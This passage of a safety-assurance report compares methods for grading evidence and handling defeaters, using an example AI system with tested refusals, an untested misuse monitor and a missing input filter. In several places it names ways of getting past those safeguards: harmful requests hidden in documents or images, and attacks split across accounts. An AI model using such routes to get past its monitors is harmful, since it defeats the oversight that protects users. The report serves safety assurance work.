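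Before any tests, a claim and its denial both have a grade of zero on the Baconian scale, because neither has passed any. The scale therefore avoids Norton's objection to ordinary probabilities and is well suited to S2.

But S3 has the same grade as S2, even though the developer knows that the filter is missing. Goodenough and colleagues take 0|*n* to mean that no information is available, which is true of S2 but not of S3. In a 2015 report that Graydon quotes, they describe Cohen's *i* as the number of favourable results once all *n* results are in. On that reading, 0|5 would mean that a claim had undergone five tests and passed none. A reviewer who saw only the grade could not know which meaning the author intended.

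A second grade, for the denial, would separate the two. The denial of S3 is that harmful requests can reach the model through the tool without passing a filter. A reviewer could list five ways in which this finding might be a mistake:

1. The inspector examined an old version of the system.
2. The filter is somewhere the inspector did not look.
3. The trial requests were too mild for a filter to block.
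4. The requests never reached the model.
5. An engineer had temporarily switched the filter off.

If the inspector has ruled out the first four, the denial has a grade of 4|5. The table writes the grades in words.

| Subclaim | Tests of the subclaim | Grade of the subclaim | Grade of its denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: refusals | Passed the first three, other two not run | 3 out of 5 | 0 out of 5 |
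| S2: monitor | None run | 0 out of 5 | 0 out of 5 |
| S3: missing filter | Failed the first | 0 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |

Only S2 has a zero in both columns. The exact grade for the denial of S3 matters little here, because any grade above zero means that somebody found evidence against the safeguard.

The same ambiguity affects grades above zero. S1's real record contains two untested conditions, but its grade would also be 3|5 if testers had attached documents and the model had then complied with a harmful request. That would be a known gap. The simplest way to avoid confusion is to write "passed", "failed" or "not run" beside each condition and treat the grade as a summary.

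### Questions that nobody asked

David Schum, who studied how people reason from evidence in law and other fields, invented an example to show why completeness matters (Schum 2005, *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence*). A group has to choose among three hypotheses before making a decision. Its members agree on their prior probabilities and apply Bayes' rule correctly, which gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.997. They act on it, but the third hypothesis turns out to be true, with disastrous results.

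Schum imagines Cohen joining the group afterwards to ask how many relevant questions it had left unanswered. There turn out to be many, including some the group knew about at the time. By acting without those answers, the group in effect assumed that they would all have been favourable. A reviewer who passes S2 makes the same assumption about all five conditions on its list.

The example doesn't show that the calculation was wrong, since something with a probability of 0.997 will sometimes turn out false. Schum also didn't want to replace Bayes' rule. He thought it measures the strength of the evidence people have, while Baconian grades measure how complete that evidence is, and that many decisions need both.

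Schum also extended Cohen's method to arguments with several steps. Graydon describes his example of a witness who reports an event. To conclude that the event happened, a listener has to accept three things:

- veracity: the witness believes what they are saying
- objectivity: the witness's belief follows from what they observed
- observational sensitivity: what they observed was accurate

The listener can ask a series of questions about each step in the argument. Any left unanswered carry over to the next step, because its conclusion depends on the earlier one.

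A test report raises similar questions. Suppose one records that the model refused all 300 requests in S1. A reviewer has five questions about whether the report matches the testers' conclusions, four about whether the testers judged the answers fairly, and three about whether their logs were accurate. If the reviewer gets favourable answers to four, three and two of these, one question remains open at each step, or three in total. Getting from the 300 refusals to S1 itself adds the two untested conditions, so the conclusion rests on five unanswered questions. The grade of 3|5 shows only the two untested conditions.

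Schum repeatedly insisted that Baconian grades cannot be meaningfully combined by algebra. Yet in an early version of the example, he combined all the steps into one expression, adding one to the numerator and denominator for each step as the benefit of the doubt. For the three steps from the report to the 300 refusals, this would give at least 12/15.

Graydon suggests a reading that removes the conflict. In this reading, the reviewer keeps a separate grade for each step and uses the count of open questions only to illustrate why a higher grade means more knowledge. One test report is at least as well supported as another if it has an equal or higher grade at every step, provided both went through the same questions in the same order. If one report does better on fair judgement and the other on accurate logs, the method does not rank them.

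### When the list changes

A grade depends on which questions people have thought of. Suppose a colleague points out that users can also hide a harmful request in an image. Adding this condition to the end of S1's list changes the grade from 3|5 to 3|6. The model has not changed and nobody has run a new test, but the developer now knows about a gap that was already in the evidence.

However, a newly recognised condition might not belong at the end of the list. If hidden images are more likely to defeat the refusals than anything else on the list, Cohen's ordering puts them first. All the later tests then have to include images too, and none of the 300 attempts did. S1 would fall to 0|6, as if it had never been tested. This is harsh, because the developer still knows that the model refused 300 typed requests. A developer who used the method strictly would have to consider the earlier results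 alongside the new grade.

A short list of conditions makes a case look better than it is. If the developer had listed only the three conditions that testers covered, the same 300 attempts would have given S1 a grade of 3|3, the highest possible. This could happen without dishonesty, because people tend to test the conditions they think of and list the ones they tested. Similarly, the participants in the fault-tree experiments paid too little attention to causes missing from the diagram.

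Cohen's method offers some protection, because the list is supposed to belong to the whole field rather than to the author of one claim. For S1, an industry body could collect the conditions that have defeated refusals in other models and require every developer to report on all of them. A developer could then leave a condition untested but could not drop it from the list unnoticed. The shared list would still miss any attack method that nobody had discovered.

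### From a rank to a count

Goodenough and colleagues replaced Cohen's variables with reasons to doubt a claim. If an author has identified *n* doubts and eliminated *i* of them, the claim gets *i*|*n*. Their example is a small program with four blocks of instructions. It runs block 1, then either block 2 or block 3, then block 4. The claim is that no block contains an error that makes the program fail every time it reaches that block. One successful test that runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 eliminates three of the four doubts, so the claim gets 3|4.

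They prefer this count to a probability, for a reason relevant to S2. If about one block in a thousand contains such an error, the probability that all four blocks are free of them is 0.996 before anyone has even run the program. The successful test raises it only to 0.999, but it moves the count from 0|4 to 3|4, which makes it much clearer how much the test achieved.

But the same test can produce a different count. If an author divides the program by its two possible paths instead of its four blocks, the test covers one path out of two, so the claim gets 1|2. Goodenough and colleagues give this example themselves and conclude that nobody should compare such figures directly. They argue that one source of doubt remains however the program is divided, because nobody has run block 3.

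*Eliminative Induction* (2013) calls the total number of doubts "not so interesting" compared with the number that remain. Its example is a claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous, which has a count of 4|6, meaning that four of six doubts have been eliminated. The two remaining doubts are that the test users and the conditions of use may have been atypical. An engineer can act on these doubts without knowing the total.

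Counting the remaining doubts works well when everyone has recognised the same doubts and only divided them up differently, but it does not help when a doubt is missing from the list. S1 has two remaining doubts with the full list and none with the short one, so leaving doubts out makes the case look better by this count, just as it did by the fraction. The count also does not distinguish S2 from S3, which both have five remaining doubts.

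Graydon objects that Goodenough and colleagues turned Cohen's rank into a count and dropped the conditions that made the rank valid. Cohen's tests are specific to one type of claim, are ordered by importance, and each include all the earlier ones. A plain count gives every doubt the same weight. Graydon imagines a claim about software that relies on a test report. The testers may have used the wrong version of the software, or random memory errors may have corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. An author who rules out only one of these doubts gets 1|2 whichever it is, although the first is far more serious.

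Goodenough and colleagues recognised that doubts differ in importance. They argued that developers would leave out trivial doubts, just as they would not pad a safety case with extremely unlikely hazards. Graydon answered that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts, as the program with four blocks shows. A case with a higher count can therefore have weaker support. This might not matter in practice if most doubts are similar enough in importance, but Graydon found no study that had tested this. He recommended renaming the count and telling its users that nobody had validated it.

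This criticism matters more for S1 than for S2. With no questions answered, S2 gets 0|5 whether the figure is a rank or a count, and a reviewer can see that the work has not started. For S1, a rank of 3|5 means the model has held up against the three most dangerous conditions on the list, while a count of 3|5 could mean it has held up against the three least dangerous.

Restoring the ranking of doubts by seriousness would be difficult because, as Graydon accepts, engineers often have no data on which of two doubts is more serious. He thinks an approximate ranking would be enough, and that engineers could still investigate the doubts in any order. He also concludes that no Baconian grade can serve as a general pass mark for assurance cases, because 4|5 on one list of doubts may represent much less support than 4|5 on another.

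In the most ambitious use of the count that Graydon reviews, Duan and colleagues proposed in 2016 to convert it into a beta distribution whose two parameters are the number of doubts eliminated and the number remaining. The proposal therefore treats an unanswered question the same way as a failed trial. S1, with three conditions passed and two not run, would get a mean of 0.6, the same as if the model had failed under both remaining conditions. S2 would not get a valid distribution, because both parameters have to be above zero.

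## Does eliminating listed doubts keep untested claims in view?

Counting unanswered questions gives the untested monitor and the missing filter the same score. Some safety engineers prefer to list the questions, each with an answer or an admission that there is none. They write each question as a defeater, and the author must address every defeater on the list.

### Three ways to doubt the refusals

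S1 has the best evidence in the example, but a critic could still attack it with each of the three types of defeater:

- A rebutting defeater would attack the claim: "The model may comply if the harmful request is in an attached document."
- An undermining defeater would attack the evidence: "The testers may have used an older version of the model than the one now in use."
- An undercutting defeater would attack the step between them: "The model did refuse all 300 requests, but the testers wrote them, and real attackers may write differently."

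These doubts need different work. A tester could answer the one about documents with new attempts, while checking the test log may be enough to answer the one about versions. To answer the doubt about wording, the developer would have to compare the 300 requests with real ones. Not everyone classifies doubts the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby, for example, use "undercutting" for any evidence that is inadequate for its claim.

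### Arguing by elimination

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed eliminative argumentation, in which the author lists reasons why a claim might be false and tries to eliminate each one. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a claim that it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow, which might be false because there is too little moisture or because it is not cold enough.

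Evidence about the temperature removes the doubt about cold, and the author marks it "OK". A storm over the Pacific removes the doubt about moisture, unless the wind changes or the storm misses the city. The author has evidence about both possibilities, but that evidence is open to further doubts, which the author accepts and marks "Res", for residual. The author also has to consider whether moisture and cold are enough for snow.

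Another mark, "UNA", means that evidence is unavailable. In a second example, a routine that sorts data may have a defect. The developer has inspected and tested the code but has no formal proof. Diemert and colleagues write two rules in advance: inspection and tests together justify moderate confidence, and adding a proof would justify more. Since the proof is marked "UNA", confidence stays moderate. By contrast, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna's calculation gave credit to a proof that nobody had checked.

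For S2, the author would list as a doubt that the monitor may not connect requests from separate accounts, and would mark the test that could settle it "UNA". A reviewer would then see that the test does not exist, and it would not count as support for the claim.

Diemert and colleagues recognise that listing doubts only replaces one question with another: "Have all doubts been identified?" An assurance case's author can reply that experienced people searched systematically, but some doubt will remain about whether the list is complete.

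### What happens to a doubt in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 keeps the usual argument that a system is safe and attaches defeaters, or doubts about the argument, to it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains that a reviewer can start with a doubt as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" and attach it to any part of the case. An investigator later makes the doubt more specific and builds a small argument beneath it to show whether it is justified.

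Suppose a reviewer doubts that the testers of S1 used the current model. If the test log shows that they did, the investigator has refuted the defeater and S1 stands. The author can keep the refuted defeater as a comment for later readers who have the same doubt. If the log shows an older model, the investigator has sustained the defeater, and the developer has to change the case and sometimes the system. Here, testers would have to repeat the attempts. The remaining option is to accept the defeater as a residual doubt and explain in writing why the risk is tolerable, given its likelihood and impact.

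### The rules for true, false and unsupported

Bloomfield and colleagues give every claim one of three statuses. "Unsupported" means that the case shows the claim to be neither true nor false. The main rules are:

| Part of the case | Status |
|---|---|
| Claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| Claim labelled as an assumption | True |
| Claim that reports a measurement | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
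| Claim that interprets a measurement | True if the evidence strongly favours it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim that depends on several subclaims | True if all of them and any side claim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim with a defeater attached | Unchanged if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
| Defeater accepted as a residual doubt | False |

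For claims that interpret a measurement, authors judge the evidence using a confirmation measure, with or without numbers. In the example, S1 has a claim that the model refused all 300 requests, which is true because the test record exists. The claim above it is that refusals fail at most 1% of the time. Good's measure for this claim was 3.3, which is strongly positive, so S1 is true. For S3, the inspector's record exists and the measure was −40, so S3 is false. S2 has nothing beneath it, so it is unsupported.

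The side claim that attackers have no fourth route is an assumption, so it counts as true. The table shows how the top claim's status would change as the developer did more work.

| Situation | S1 | S2 | S3 | Top claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | True | Unsupported | False | Unsupported |
| Tests show that the monitor works | True | True | False | Unsupported |
| The developer installs a filter and tests show that it works | True | Unsupported | True | Unsupported |
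| Both | True | True | True | True |

The top claim is therefore unsupported if either S2 or S3 is unsupported, and more clean attempts for S1 would not change this. If the developer had installed a filter but not tested it, S3 would still be unsupported.

An untested item within a defeater can also leave a case's claim unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues imagine an electrician who has installed a light. The bulb, switch and wiring all work, but a critic objects that any of them might soon fail. The bulb is a long-lasting LED, which answers part of the objection. Nobody has investigated how long the switch and wiring will last, so the objection as a whole is unsupported. This makes the claim that the light is OK unsupported too, even though nothing is known to be wrong with the light.

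### Why false does not pass upward

S3 is false, which leaves the top claim unsupported but doesn't make it false, because the reasoning step applies only when all three subclaims are true. Harmful requests can reach the model through the tool without passing a filter, but the model might still refuse them. Concluding from the missing filter that the model will help attackers would be a fallacy called denying the antecedent. For example, rain makes a street wet, but a lack of rain doesn't mean the street is dry, since somebody may have washed it.

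The inference would be legitimate if the top claim could be true only when every subclaim was true. But the Clarissa software, which supports Assurance 2.0, does not interpret the wording of claims, so it cannot recognise steps where this holds. An author with evidence against the top claim can instead attach an exact defeater, which states the opposite of a claim. If testers had obtained useful attack instructions through the tool, the author could attach the statement "The model gives meaningful help with serious cyberattacks" and cite the results. The defeater would be true, so the top claim would be false.

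Without such evidence, a reviewer who reads only the top line sees "unsupported" whether the problem is an untested monitor, a missing filter or both. The next level down usually shows the difference, but not always. Suppose the author records the inspector's finding, "There is no filter," as an ordinary defeater attached to S3. The defeater is true, but under the rules it makes S3 unsupported instead of false, because an ordinary defeater can cast doubt on a claim without disproving it. S3 now has the same status as S2. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the reader must check the defeater's own status. A true defeater means the argument, and possibly the system, needs repair, while an unsupported one means the investigation is unfinished.

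An inconclusive claim is also unsupported, because evidence that is too weak or too mixed gives a confirmation measure near zero. The reader again has to check the claims beneath it to tell it from an untested claim. A safeguard that failed 10 of 20 trials would have a true claim about those trials beneath it, whereas S2 has nothing beneath it.

When Bloomfield and colleagues published these rules in May 2024, the software did not yet support the reasoning that makes claims false. It could only separate true claims from unsupported ones, so users would have had to tell S2 from S3 by reading the case.

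### Where the rules trust the author

The rules are strict about missing evidence but lenient about the quality of evidence and reasoning. Suppose the author places under S2 a report showing that the monitor caught 300 attacks from single accounts. The software checks that the report is there, but not whether it is relevant. If the author writes that the report strongly confirms S2, the software marks S2 as true until somebody attaches a defeater. It also treats reasoning steps as sound by default.

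Relabeling S2 as an assumption is even easier, and makes it true without any evidence. The method requires a written justification for every assumption, but the software does not assess the justification. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest using temporary assumptions in place of missing evidence, so that authors can check whether the rest of the argument fits together. If the developer did this for S2, then repaired S3 and forgot that the assumption was temporary, the top claim would become true with the monitor still untested.

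A doubt that nobody has raised has no effect. If the author had never thought of split-up attacks, the case would contain only S1 and S3, and a working filter would be enough to make the top claim true. The only protection is the side claim that attackers have no other route, which is itself an assumption in the example.

Eliminative arguments have the same problem. To refute the statement "the light is faulty", someone could list the possible faults and refute each one. Read literally, however, the published rule for such a list makes the statement true if any listed fault is real and leaves it unsupported otherwise, but never makes it false. This is logically correct, because the light might have a fault that nobody listed. To refute the statement, the author must also claim that the list is complete and give evidence for that claim.

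Bloomfield and colleagues chose these defaults after considering an alternative in which reviewers would tick a box beside each step they judged sound. They preferred defeaters because a defeater also records why someone thinks a step is unsound. The software can then include these objections when it checks the whole argument, so it does not need to check soundness separately.

Bloomfield and colleagues also do not treat a true top claim as proof that a system is safe. A case is valid if its parts fit together, and sound if people have judged its evidence and reasoning to be good. It is indefeasible if no credible new information would change that judgement. The software checks only validity. People have to assess the rest, and they should deliberately look for doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues left methods for finding doubts to a separate report.

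This is a good defence of how the method treats objections that people have raised. It is less convincing for a step with no defeater, because the absence could mean that someone examined the step and found nothing wrong, or that nobody examined it. A reviewer can tick off a checklist item carelessly, but a signed tick at least shows who claims to have looked. A developer could use both, recording defeaters for objections and the name and date of the last review for each step.

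Bloomfield and Rushby earlier proposed a more cautious approach. If the subclaims in a step suggest the claim above them but do not guarantee it, a tool could add a side claim labelled "something missing here". With no evidence beneath it, the side claim would stay unsupported, as a reminder to everyone that the step is incomplete. Somebody would still have to notice the gap.

### Marks in other notations

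Many authors draw their cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), where they can mark a claim "undeveloped" if it still needs argument and evidence. This mark suits S2, but it is itself ambiguous because the author may already have test results and not have added them yet.

SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021) added a dialectic extension, a set of symbols for recording challenges. A dashed arrow runs from a challenge to the part of the argument it disputes, and a cross covers anything a challenge has defeated. SCSC's slides, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), link the extension to Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases.

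In GSN, a reader could therefore tell S2 and S3 apart immediately, because S2 would be undeveloped and S3 would have a cross. But the cross does not automatically change the claim above it. The wider effect of a defeated element is "a matter for expert judgement", according to the standard as quoted by Bloomfield and colleagues. A reviewer who saw only the top of the diagram might find no sign of either problem.

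GSN also has a symbol for assumptions. Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a manual for diagramming software, describes an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An author who relabelled S2 as an assumption would have to use that symbol, and a reviewer could question the choice.

The Object Management Group's SACM standard has "needsSupport" and "defeated" flags that would separate S2 from S3, but two of its other flags could hide an untested claim. The OMG uses "axiomatic" for a claim declared true as an axiom and "asCited" for a claim that relies on another claim. The author could flag S2 "asCited" and point to the monitor supplier's claim that its product detects misuse. A reviewer would then have to open the supplier's case to find out whether anyone had tested split-up attacks. The standard is more informative about known gaps. An example in version 2.3 links a defeated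 claim to the counter-evidence, so a reader could go straight from S3 to the inspector's record.

Hawkins and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which is to write two arguments. The author uses the safety argument to explain how the developer controls each hazard, and a separate confidence argument to explain why a sceptical reader should believe the safety argument. The author adds a numbered marker wherever the safety argument relies on a reasoning step, a piece of context or an item of evidence. For each marker, the author must use the confidence argument to give grounds for belief, show that they have identified the remaining gaps in knowledge, and explain why those gaps are acceptable.

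For the evidence behind S1, this would require the author to look for gaps, such as the absence of attempts with attached documents. A step that nobody had examined would have a marker with no confidence argument, whereas under Assurance 2.0 the step would count as sound. However, Hawkins and colleagues accept that writing a confidence argument for every marker may be impractical in a large case, so authors may have to concentrate on the most important ones. A missing confidence argument could then mean either that the author gave the step low priority or that they forgot it.

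The table compares how the methods would record the two problems.

| Method | Untested monitor (S2) | Missing filter (S3) | Effect on the top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminative argumentation | Test marked "UNA" | Counter-evidence against the claim | The author's written rules decide |
| Assurance 2.0 | Unsupported | False | Automatically unsupported |
| GSN, version 3 | Undeveloped | Cross over the claim | Experts decide |
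| SACM | "needsSupport" | "defeated" | The author sets a separate flag |
| Separate confidence argument | Gap with no evidence | Counter-evidence | The author argues whether it matters |

### Do authors find enough doubts?

All of these methods depend on someone thinking of the right doubts. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) is the most detailed account from industry and concerns an operating system made by BlackBerry QNX. The company prepared six assurance cases for it between 2010 and 2016, and all satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company used eliminative argumentation and found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. It fixed some immediately. For those that needed more time, it sent the certification body thirteen requests, each acknowledging a problem and setting out a plan to resolve it.

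Hobbs attributes much of this to asking people for exceptions to a claim instead of asking whether it holds. Programmers had to publish the results of an automated code check with every change they submitted for review. When asked whether they followed this rule, they had always said yes. When asked whether they could think of an exception, some said that colleagues did not always publish new results after a reviewer sent the code back for changes. This had worried them for some time, but they had had no occasion to mention it. For S2, a similar question would be, "Can you think of a kind of misuse that nobody has tried on the monitor?"

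The team also questioned its fault injection tests, in which testers introduce errors to see how the system copes. It could not rule out that the injected errors differed from the random ones that occur in real use, so it began making the tests more realistic. This doubt was an undercutting defeater, because the test results were correct but did not fully justify the conclusion.

Hobbs had no comparison group and acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found the problems he describes. His figures are also close to those from a practitioner whom Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed. The two accounts may describe the same product, so they should not count as independent evidence. Finding twenty more problems shows that the earlier lists were incomplete, but not how many problems were still missing from the new one.

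Published cases are even less informative. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues searched 20 years of literature and often found partial assurance cases that did not mention defeaters. They ended up with only six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on drones. From these they derived seven broad categories of defeater, which authors can use as a checklist.

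The checklist includes the argument from ignorance, such as concluding that a drone's battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. But a checklist based on published cases will mostly contain familiar doubts, and Gohar and colleagues warn that it could miss new kinds of risk.

A list can also be complete but too vague to use. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." They reviewed 46 papers, identified 16 things a good defeater record should include, and designed a standard card with fields for them. The fields include the source of the doubt, its possible impact, who raised it, and any risk left after a fix. Each card also has a status, such as open, mitigated or residual.

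A doubt's status alone would not distinguish S2 from S3. In one example, a doubt about a drone's system for avoiding other aircraft is marked "open", although test flights had already shown that the system sometimes reacted late. A doubt about the untested monitor would also be open. A reader would have to check the source field, which shows whether a doubt came from observed failures or from concern about what might happen.

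Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards in two case studies but have not yet studied how other people use them. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which an author leaves out or misclassifies serious doubts to make a case look strong. For example, a developer could fill in 50 careful cards about minor doubts but leave out the one about split-up attacks.

### Doubts suggested by language models

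Several researchers have asked language models to suggest defeaters, partly because a model may raise doubts the author missed. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 claims from two assurance cases and compared its suggestions with defeaters written by people. One case, for a system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from unstable particle beams, had 61 claims and 103 defeaters. The other, for a drone's battery, had 6 claims and 20 defeaters.

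In both cases, the model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 defeaters, or about 14% of the total. Finding many of these required questioning an assumption hidden in a claim. For example, one claim about the collider relied on monitoring a 10 MHz signal. A human analyst had asked whether this was the right signal, but the model did not generate this defeater.

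The model also suggested five reasonable doubts about the drone that people had overlooked, including interference from birds, which do attack drones. But other suggestions were repetitive or far-fetched, such as doubts about budgets.

GPT-3.5 is now old, and newer models would probably do better. A more lasting limitation is that the model was given only one claim at a time, without the evidence. It could have suggested that attackers might split a request over several accounts, but it could not have detected that the developer had not tested for this. Gohar and colleagues left the question of whether models can judge if the evidence resolves a doubt to later work.

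*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reports a related objection from Graydon, who found that such work had redefined defeaters as hazards or failure conditions instead of flaws in the reasoning. The doubt about birds fits this description because it concerns a danger to the drone. Such dangers are useful to know about, but a general search for them may not replace an ordinary safety analysis.

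Rohlinger and colleagues also examined how consistently people judge these suggestions. In an earlier study by Viger and colleagues, GPT-4 produced 172 defeaters for the collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control. Two reviewers rated how well each defeater described the flaw, its location and why it mattered. They scored each part 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

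The reviewers' agreement was poor. Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It equals (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers agreed on 42 of the 75 reasons given in the cruise control defeaters, or 56%, while chance alone would have produced about 57%, so kappa was −0.024. The highest kappa for any part of either case was 0.442.

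These values are less alarming than they look, because each reviewer gave a 0 to only one of the 75 reasons. The disagreement was mostly about whether a reason was generic or specific. For S2, even a generic reason might prompt someone to check whether a test exists.

To make the ratings more consistent, Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program mainly on defeaters that the reviewers had rated alike, and tested it on those they had rated differently. They report an average F1 score of 0.84 (F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1). But they seem to have counted a match with either reviewer as correct, which is easy to achieve when one has given a 1 and the other a 2. The same program scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with each reviewer separately.

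The program also gave the top rating to the reasons in 40 of 42 cruise control defeaters, while the two reviewers gave it to 27 and 22. Its ratings would therefore be little help to a developer deciding which doubts on a long list to investigate first.

Most researchers who have used language models to find defeaters chose OpenAI's GPT models, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), so it is unclear how well the results apply to other models. Comparing a model's list of doubts with a person's cannot reveal doubts that both missed. The fault-tree experiments avoided this problem because the researchers knew which branches they had removed. Researchers could do the same with an assurance case by deleting the test results for one claim, or the whole claim, and counting how many reviewers and models notice.

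## Can strong evidence elsewhere hide an untested claim?

Combining the confidence in every subclaim into one figure for the top claim can hide that S2 is untested, even from a reviewer who had noticed it. Good evidence for the other subclaims may outweigh the missing evidence for S2, an effect known as masking. How much masking matters depends on the rule for combining the figures.

### Three rules for twenty claims

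Suppose the developer has installed and tested the filter in S3 and expanded the case to 20 subclaims, all of which must be true for the top claim to follow. Tests justify a confidence of 0.95 in 19 of them. Nobody has tested S2, so the author enters 0.5 for it. The author could then use any of three rules:

- Weighted average: multiply each subclaim's confidence by a weight and add the results. The weights add up to 1, and equal weights give an ordinary average.
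- Product: multiply the confidences together. If the subclaims are independent, this gives the probability that all of them are true.
- Sum of doubts: subtract each confidence from 1 to get a doubt, add up the doubts, and subtract the total from 1. A negative result counts as 0. This is the lowest possible probability that all the subclaims are true, however they depend on each other.

With equal weights, the results are:

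average: (19 × 0.95 + 0.5) / 20 = 0.93

product: 0.95^19 × 0.5 = 0.19

sum of doubts: 1 − (19 × 0.05 + 0.5) = −0.45, which counts as 0

The author could also leave S2 out or enter the full range from 0 to 1. The last row shows the result if testers examined the monitor and justified a confidence of 0.95.

| Treatment of S2 | Average | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested, entered as 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0 |
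| Untested, left out | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Untested, entered as 0 to 1 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0 to 0.38 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Tested, entered as 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0 |

A reviewer who required an average of 0.9 would approve the case in every row. Entering a range for S2 does little to prevent this, because S2 has only a twentieth of the weight, so its range of 0 to 1 adds only 0.05 to the width of the average's range.

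The probability that all 20 subclaims are true is at most 0.5, the probability of the least likely one, so the average of 0.93 is too high an estimate of it. If each subclaim covers one route for misuse, and the next attack is equally likely to come by any of them, the average is the chance that the attack meets a working safeguard. But attackers look for the route with the weakest safeguard, so the average is a poor guide to misuse.

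Under all three rules, leaving S2 out also gives a result at least as good as testing the monitor successfully, and under the product and the sum of doubts it gives a better one.

### Why a low result is hard to interpret

The product and the sum of doubts are highly sensitive to S2, but they also fall when many well-tested claims each leave a little doubt. Twenty tested claims at 0.92 have a product of 0.19, the same as 19 claims at 0.95 and one untested claim at 0.5. A developer who saw only the 0.19 would not know whether to improve all the evidence slightly or run one missing test.

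Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a small part of a cyber misuse case. The claim is that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. To do this, the developer must detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within five, and switch the system off within one more. The argument has seven components: evidence and a side claim for each of these three steps, and another side claim for the step that joins them. With illustrative values, the product was about 0.2 and the sum of doubts was 0.

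They then calculated how much confidence *p* each component would need for an overall confidence of 95%:

sum of doubts: 7*p* − 6 = 0.95, so *p* = 0.9929

product: *p*^7 = 0.95, so *p* = 0.9927

Both rules require about 99.3%. By the same arithmetic, 20 components would need about 99.7% each. Testers might reach such figures for S1, where about 490 attempts without a failure, instead of 300, would justify 99.3% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, assuming a uniform prior. But Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to reach for claims that depend on judgements about the future. A whole safety case also has far more than seven components. If one of the seven were untested and assigned a confidence of 50%, the total could not exceed 50%, even with complete certainty about the other six.

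Bloomfield and Rushby earlier proposed the product and the sum of doubts, but no longer recommend either for general use. They found that confidence in the top claim was always very low and depended little on how the argument was built. They still consider the product correct when each subclaim depends on the one before it, as in the seven-day example, and think both rules can help show where an argument needs more investigation.

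### Matching the rule to the argument

In their newer method, Bloomfield and Rushby choose a rule according to how the subclaims relate to each other. When subclaims cover separate hazards, they use an average weighted to reflect each hazard's share of the risk. When subclaims are different kinds of evidence for the same conclusion, they multiply the doubts. For example, if testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an independent analysis of the code gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

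The rule used to combine confidence in subclaims can matter more than the confidence figures themselves. If three subclaims have confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, multiplying them gives an overall confidence of 0.61, and averaging them gives 0.85. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives 0.55, while subtracting their product from 1 gives 0.997. The author therefore has to justify the rule as carefully as the evidence.

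S1, S2 and S3 cover separate routes for misuse, so this method would combine them with a weighted average, the rule most prone to masking in the 20-claim example. Multiplying doubts can be even worse for untested items. If one test gives a confidence of 0.95 and the author enters 0.5 for a second test that nobody has run, the total rises from 0.95 to 1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. The missing test raises confidence, as the unchecked proof did in Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna's example.

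### Counterexamples to nine methods

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 methods for calculating confidence. They tried to reproduce each method's published example, then changed it to see whether the result remained plausible. They found counterexamples for nine methods, six of which allowed masking. The other three could not be tested this way, because two had no worked example and the third's example was unsuitable for making variants.

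Their most detailed example uses the method of Ayoub and colleagues, which divides belief into sufficient, insufficient and uncommitted shares. The system has 21 hazards. A formal proof shows that the developer eliminated each of the first 20, while tests and a fault tree support the claim about the last. The method averages the shares for all 21 hazards with equal weights.

Graydon and Holloway then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into the software that checked the proof for hazard 20, so the proof did not show what it was meant to. They changed its sufficient share from 0.80 to 0.05 and its insufficient share from 0.10 to 0.90. In another version, the system's operating history showed that hazard 21 occurred far more often than the limit allowed.

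| Version | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for every hazard | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Hazard 20 scored as mostly insufficient | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Hazard 20 scored as mostly uncommitted | 0.765 | 0.098 | 0.137 |
| Hazard 21 occurs too often | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

Ayoub and colleagues rejected an argument whose uncommitted share was very high relative to its sufficient share. All of these versions would pass that test, even the one that contains direct evidence of danger.

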